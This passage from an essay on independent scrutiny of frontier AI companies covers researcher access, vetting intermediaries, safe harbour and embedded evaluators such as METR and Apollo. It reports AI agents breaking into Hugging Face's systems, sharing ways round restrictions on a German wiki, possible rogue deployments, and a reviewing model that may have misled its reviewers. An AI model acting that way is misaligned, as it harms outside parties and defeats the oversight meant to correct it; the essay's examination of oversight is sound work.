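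There is little direct evidence that AI companies punish critics by removing access. AISI received Mythos Preview early and still published the model's failure on one of AISI's simulated networks. But researchers who keep quiet to protect their access leave no record of it, so the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance.

Project Glasswing shows that a contract can stop people from speaking even when nobody is trying to suppress criticism. Its members originally worked under confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic says they had requested. That is plausible, since a bank wouldn't want others to discuss security flaws in its systems. Anthropic later let members share findings and good practice with other companies, regulators and the public. Around the same time, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about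 urgent cyber risks. The change helps people who need to repair software, but it is less clear that it would protect a member who wanted to publish an unfavourable comparison between Mythos and a rival.

### An intermediary that does the vetting

An outside body can vet applicants so that the company doesn't choose its own critics. IBBIS does this for Microsoft's protein-design data. SOMAR, a social media archive at the University of Michigan, does it for the data from the Meta election studies, which it now holds. SOMAR says researchers apply with ethics paperwork and a data use agreement, then work inside a secure virtual environment.

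An intermediary's independence depends on its funding and staff. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program permanently, which is safer than a yearly grant that the company could threaten to stop. But an IBBIS employee co-wrote a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), and IBBIS also controls access to that study's restricted data. Someone who wanted to refute the study would have to request the data from an organisation with a stake in it. IBBIS could reduce the conflict by keeping employees who co-wrote a study out of decisions about access to its data.

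The intermediary also needs a way to stop restricting material. Microsoft's arrangement allows for declassification once the risk subsides. Wittmann and colleagues cite laboratory work with harmless proteins which suggests that current design tools may not produce proteins that both function and evade updated screening software, but they still withhold the supplementary data as a potential information hazard. They expect design tools to improve, and if IBBIS treated that as a reason to keep the data closed, the restriction could last as long as the field keeps advancing. Their paper reports how well the screening tools performed, without naming the providers, so readers can learn the main result without the hazardous details.

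Universities could do some of the vetting instead. *Know Your Scientist* proposes that research institutions vouch for their staff, because they already check them through hiring, training and biosafety review. This would suit academics better than going through an account representative, but it would shut out independent researchers. An institution may also be untrustworthy itself. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic linked the project to a military research institute, although the grant application described the researchers as civilians.

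NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching the level of access to the risk of the tool, so that not every biologist would need strict vetting. But someone still has to rate the tools, and an intermediary can release only what a developer gives it. The proposal therefore answers the objection that companies pick friendly researchers much better than the objection that they decide what counts as dangerous.

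### Safe harbour and publication rights

A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith tests that follow agreed rules. Researchers need this protection because testing a safeguard often means behaving like an attacker. For example, Anthropic prohibits requests with a stated malicious intent in every tier of its cyber program, but a researcher testing whether Claude would help an extortionist may have to write such a request.

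Safe harbour mainly addresses the fear of retaliation. It could protect people who study a public model without joining any scheme, but it doesn't give anyone access to a withheld one. The parties would have to define good faith, since a real attacker could claim to be doing research. Registering a test plan with an intermediary beforehand would help distinguish researchers from attackers. A company's promise can't protect a researcher from criminal law or from a government order like the one that suspended Fable 5, so full protection would need legislation.

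Guaranteed publication rights would let researchers report what they found even if it embarrassed the company. A large company will sometimes agree to this, as Meta did, and the academics on that project used the right to publish work that they and Meta interpreted differently. An AI company would reasonably want time to ask researchers to remove dangerous details. A fixed period, such as the 90 days customary in software security, would prevent it from delaying publication indefinitely, and an outside reviewer could settle disputes about what was dangerous. But researchers would still need the company's permission to begin, and the right to publish would help little if the company had ruled out the most revealing experiments.

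### Access deeper than a chat window

Many tests require more than querying a model. Researchers who can query it without filters can measure what it does, but may miss abilities that a different method would bring out. Those who can retrain it can test how easily an attacker could remove its refusals. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3, whose weights were public, but outside researchers can't do it to Mythos. Researchers also need access to the model's internal activity to study what happens inside it as it answers, and to its training data to trace a bias to its source.

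Anthropic is extending access to Mythos mostly by giving users the model's output rather than direct control of it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer a model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a finished product such as a patch. Anthropic's Claude Security service therefore runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The company has also set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

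The argument is sound for defence, because a hospital that needs repaired software doesn't need access to the model that repaired it. But a researcher who receives only patches can't find out what the model would do for an attacker, how often it failed, or whether Anthropic has described it accurately. So a scheme can reach many more people without making independent study any easier.

Deeper access would answer much of the objection about independent checks, because researchers could choose their own methods instead of relying on the tests a product allows. It would also increase the risk of theft, especially if they received the weights. One compromise is a secure environment like SOMAR's, where researchers can run their own experiments on the weights but can't copy them out. Judging from the Meta project, the rules would have to guarantee researchers a full list of the data and tools available,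 the right to run code without company staff at the controls, and freedom to choose the order of their work. Providing the computing and checking what leaves the environment would be expensive, so it would probably serve fewer researchers than a relaxed filter does.

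## The reply that outside reviewers can check for everyone else

A secure environment for deep access would serve only a few researchers, so everyone else would have to rely on what those few reported. Defenders of withholding reply that this can be enough. Under external review, a company gives outsiders access to its non-public models, data or documents, and they publish their conclusions. Defenders argue that the public doesn't need to see a working exploit if somebody trustworthy has seen it and describes it honestly, much as investors rarely see a company's invoices but can read the signed opinion of an auditor who has checked them.

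When a company withholds research as dangerous, it may also withhold the evidence that the research is dangerous. External review could solve this problem, because the company can show a reviewer its best evidence without spreading it. But everyone else still has to decide whether to believe the reviewer, and they can judge that mostly by the terms on which the reviewer worked.

### What makes a review independent

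Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes four conditions for outside evaluators that Anthropic named in October 2026. Evaluators need expertise, including the ability to notice when a test fails because the model is only pretending to behave well. They also need financial and operational independence from the company, enough access to learn how it trained its models and how the safeguards work, and the freedom to publish without prior restraint.

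The list leaves out who picks the evaluator. A company that picks its own can pick a lenient one. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them.

Payment is a related problem, since a reviewer who depends on fees has a reason to please the client. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that has assessed models from most of the leading American companies, says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for this work. It accepts access and free tokens, the units of text by which developers bill their customers. Refusing fees makes METR less dependent on the companies, but they can still end its access, and someone else has to pay its staff. In *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report that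 Formosa Deportiva reposted, Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will fund the evaluators and thinks they need a viable business model.

Scope matters because a reviewer can answer every question accurately and still leave readers with the wrong impression if the company left out the awkward questions. Access also matters, because a reviewer can learn from records what a model did, but needs to run the model to learn what it would do in other circumstances.

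Companies also want to remove confidential details before publication. CNA reports that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over redactions. Readers can't settle such a dispute, but they can learn about it if the reviewer is free to disclose it.

The same applies to refusals. Suppose that half of all models have a serious problem, that reviewers reach the right verdict nine times in ten, and that companies commission a review half the time and suppress every unfavourable one. If no report appears, people don't know whether a company suppressed a review or never asked for one. The chance that the model has a serious problem is then

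(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ [(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)] ≈ 63 percent.

If people know that a reviewer finished the review and the company blocked the report, the chance is 90 percent. The public would therefore learn a good deal, and nothing dangerous, if a rule made companies announce every review and every refusal.

Evaluators have begun to write standards on these points. METR (2025) says its staff contributed to one called AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.

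### From company approval to public disagreement

METR's terms have changed considerably since 2025. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 that year, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and said that no other report on its website had needed such approval, so readers could treat the findings with more caution.

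In May 2026 METR published a review of a report that Anthropic had issued in February on the risks of its models, with a section on AI that automates research and development. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had drawn partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR thought gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

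External review should be able to produce results like this, but this one leaves out a question that critics of withholding care about. Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that the company did not publish, including internal test suites and monitoring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* checked whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but states that it did not assess whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

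METR's first Frontier Risk Report, also from May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used the models themselves. METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. METR judged it plausible that the companies' own AI agents had both the ability and a reason to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without anyone knowing.

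The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which advised METR on the negotiations, describes private reports for the companies alongside the public one. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used publicly, according to a METR thread reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

METR organised the assessment as an industry pilot and took no fee, so it wasn't working for any of the companies, although each of them could have declined to take part. The weak point is redaction, since a reader can't fully weigh a conclusion about four companies' internal agents if those companies chose which internal facts to release. Still, METR published a conclusion that was unflattering to all four.

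### Six days at OpenAI

METR's next major review followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe its terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for its models.

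On 29 July the reviewers agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Most of the questions resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the cybersecurity test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI said it chose the dates because a model first gained administrator access to a relevant system on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The reviewers' records supported the second date, but checking the first was outside their remit.

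Those dates excluded earlier activity in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and investigation were. These exclusions cover most of what an outsider would want to know before trusting the company with its next model.

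OpenAI originally planned for two days on its premises. It invited the reviewers back twice, and the data arrived in stages.

| On site | Records of agents' work | Messages between agents | How complete the data was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then the full 1.2 million late on the last day | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The same | About 30 percent of agents' activity, by OpenAI's later estimate |
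| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of them already supplied | The same | A little over 90 percent |

On 3 August the reviewers asked for broader data. They also offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option because assembling everything would take much longer. The reviewers warned in their second draft that they might have missed important events. OpenAI then confirmed how incomplete the records were and assembled a larger set.

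To test that set, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They found the exact action that sent 93 of them and identified the likely agent for six more. This was a good check because it didn't depend on OpenAI's word that the records were complete. But the reviewers could do it only because OpenAI gave them more time and data than it had promised. If the work had ended on 31 July, they would have written their report from less than a third of the relevant activity.

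The reviewers never got to test the internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the reviewers could only study what the model had already done. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they relied on datasets that OpenAI supplied at their request.

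The reviewers also depended on an OpenAI model because there was so much material to read. They had some 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The reviewers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that the reviewers did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

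OpenAI let the reviewers describe the scope and terms of their work, but could redact any other non-public information. The reviewers' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. They stated at the top of the public report that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

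A statement like this is useful because it comes from people who have seen the removed passages. If OpenAI had cut something crucial and refused to let them say so, they could have left the statement out or changed it, and readers would have noticed. But the statement can't cover evidence that OpenAI never gave them.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Michael Wagner described much the same problem in the Meta election studies as independence by permission. The reviewers' admission is more direct evidence about the effect of this pressure than the absence of complaints from other evaluators.

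Their report is therefore good evidence about the attack on Hugging Face during one week in July. It can't reassure anyone about OpenAI's agents in general, because OpenAI's terms excluded that question.

### What two researchers found without permission

Around the time METR published its report, two people with no access to OpenAI found another incident. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents when they found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. Agents had been using the site to exchange ways to get round restrictions. Reuters reported the discovery on 4 September.

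The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* describes the two researchers' evidence that the agents were OpenAI's as only circumstantial. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to the company, and server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many others use. The link is more convincing because Reuters found that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and had not made it public.

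According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had said in a conference presentation that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. But The Next Web criticised the company for publishing categories of risk while keeping back specific instances. A general admission gives outsiders little to investigate unless it names the websites involved.

The wiki activity dated from May, before the period OpenAI had set for METR's investigation. A reviewer who kept to the agreed dates would have had no reason to look for it. Von Arx and Byrd could look wherever they liked and publish what they found, and they had no access that anyone could threaten to end.

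Their method works only when a model leaves traces in public, so they could never have found misbehaviour that stayed on OpenAI's servers. They also could not read the agents' reasoning or confirm whose agents they were. METR's reviewers could do both. But people who search from outside can show whether a company's list of incidents is complete, which a reviewer who works from that list can't.

### Embedded evaluators

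On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators work inside a company for an extended period, with access like an employee's. They can follow a model through training and ask staff why they made a decision, which is hard to do in a six-day visit.

The first outside reviewer Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard.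 It may still do competent work, but it risks losing other business as well as this contract if it displeases Anthropic.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much closer to an independent review. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

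This improves on the August terms at OpenAI, which let the company redact anything non-public. It also goes further than the companies first wanted. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

So far METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic's middle tier lets evaluators publish without approval but gives them less access than METR has. In the lowest of the three tiers, an evaluator conducts a narrow review and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, although Anthropic makes some of its strongest claims of danger on that subject. The company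 has said it may expand SecureBio's rights later.

Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff, while six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The comparison also fails on a more basic point, because bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't choose them, limit them to certain subjects or remove them.

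OpenAI signed its own agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may withhold or redact confidential information |
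| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a second assessment still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

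Some of Apollo's terms are strong. OpenAI can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess. But it can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. This keeps rumours out of the report, though it also lets OpenAI delay or block a true account that is undocumented. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

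That protection depends on employees being willing to talk. Before OpenAI signed the agreements, it fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious with Apollo.

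Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the agreements fall well short of the access Altman promised. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which staff they may speak to. Mother Jones isn't a neutral observer, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support its main points. Mowshowitz considers the pilots valuable work by credible organisations, but he reaches a similar verdict. He notes that the assessors are there only briefly and have no access to OpenAI's internal chat. None will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

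OpenAI disclosed some of these limits. It acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. It called the agreements a first phase and said further embedded work would follow. Transluce, for example, expects broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027. If that happens, the November terms will look like a cautious start, but they do not oblige OpenAI to go further.

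### Promises and legal duties

OpenAI linked its agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which leading AI companies agreed in September to independent assessments of their safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under the accord, companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC. The accord is voluntary. A company that hired Accenture and one that admitted METR on its October terms could both claim to have complied, although the public would learn much more from one review than from the other.

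State laws have focused more on disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. The Decoder lists it with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. Amodei has since written that transparency is no longer enough. He wants qualified third parties to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw unsafe models. He compares this to the inspections that aircraft must pass before they fly.

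The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already provides for compulsory access. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if a company's documents don't settle whether it has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that doesn't provide it. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for enforcing these rules. On paper, they remove the company's control over the choice of reviewer, the scope and the access, all of which weakened the August review at OpenAI. The Act doesn't guarantee that the public will see the results.

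The United States has no comparable power for investigating an AI incident. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, say no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate what happened at Hugging Face. As far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in organisations such as METR. METR's own proposal, as The Decoder describes it, is more modest. Companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would ideally investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation.

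Courts may compel some disclosure in the meantime. Fifteen state attorneys general have ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the Hugging Face incident, and in November California sued the company, citing 80 incidents that it says showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents it would not show a reviewer it had invited. But it starts after something has gone wrong, and the parties may spend years arguing before the public sees the evidence.

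### Who checks a government evaluator

A government evaluator with legal powers could work without the company permission that METR depends on. The company wouldn't choose or pay the evaluator, and would face a penalty for refusing it access. But critics of withholding would still want to know who set the evaluator's questions and whether it could publish findings that its own government disliked.

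For example, the US Commerce Department cited its testing centre, CAISI, as the source of the technical assessment behind the order suspending Claude Fable 5. Shortly before, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. If so, the public could read neither the evidence behind the order nor any CAISI findings that counted against it. Britain's AISI did publish a failure by Mythos Preview alongside the model's successes, but it was able to test the model because Anthropic let it.

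Governments also have their own interests in the result. A ministry that wants to attract AI companies may prefer a mild report, and a security service may want to keep a model's hacking ability to itself. Expertise is limited too. METR works with AISI, belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Its help makes those bodies more competent, but if they all rely on the same few specialists, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams.

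Most of the terms evaluators have sought from companies would also work for governments. A public body could publish its questions before it starts, list the material it asked for and didn't receive, and say whether anyone removed a passage that mattered to its conclusions. It could also give its tests and data to a second team, chosen by the legislature or another country, to repeat part of the work. It could do all of this without publishing dangerous details.
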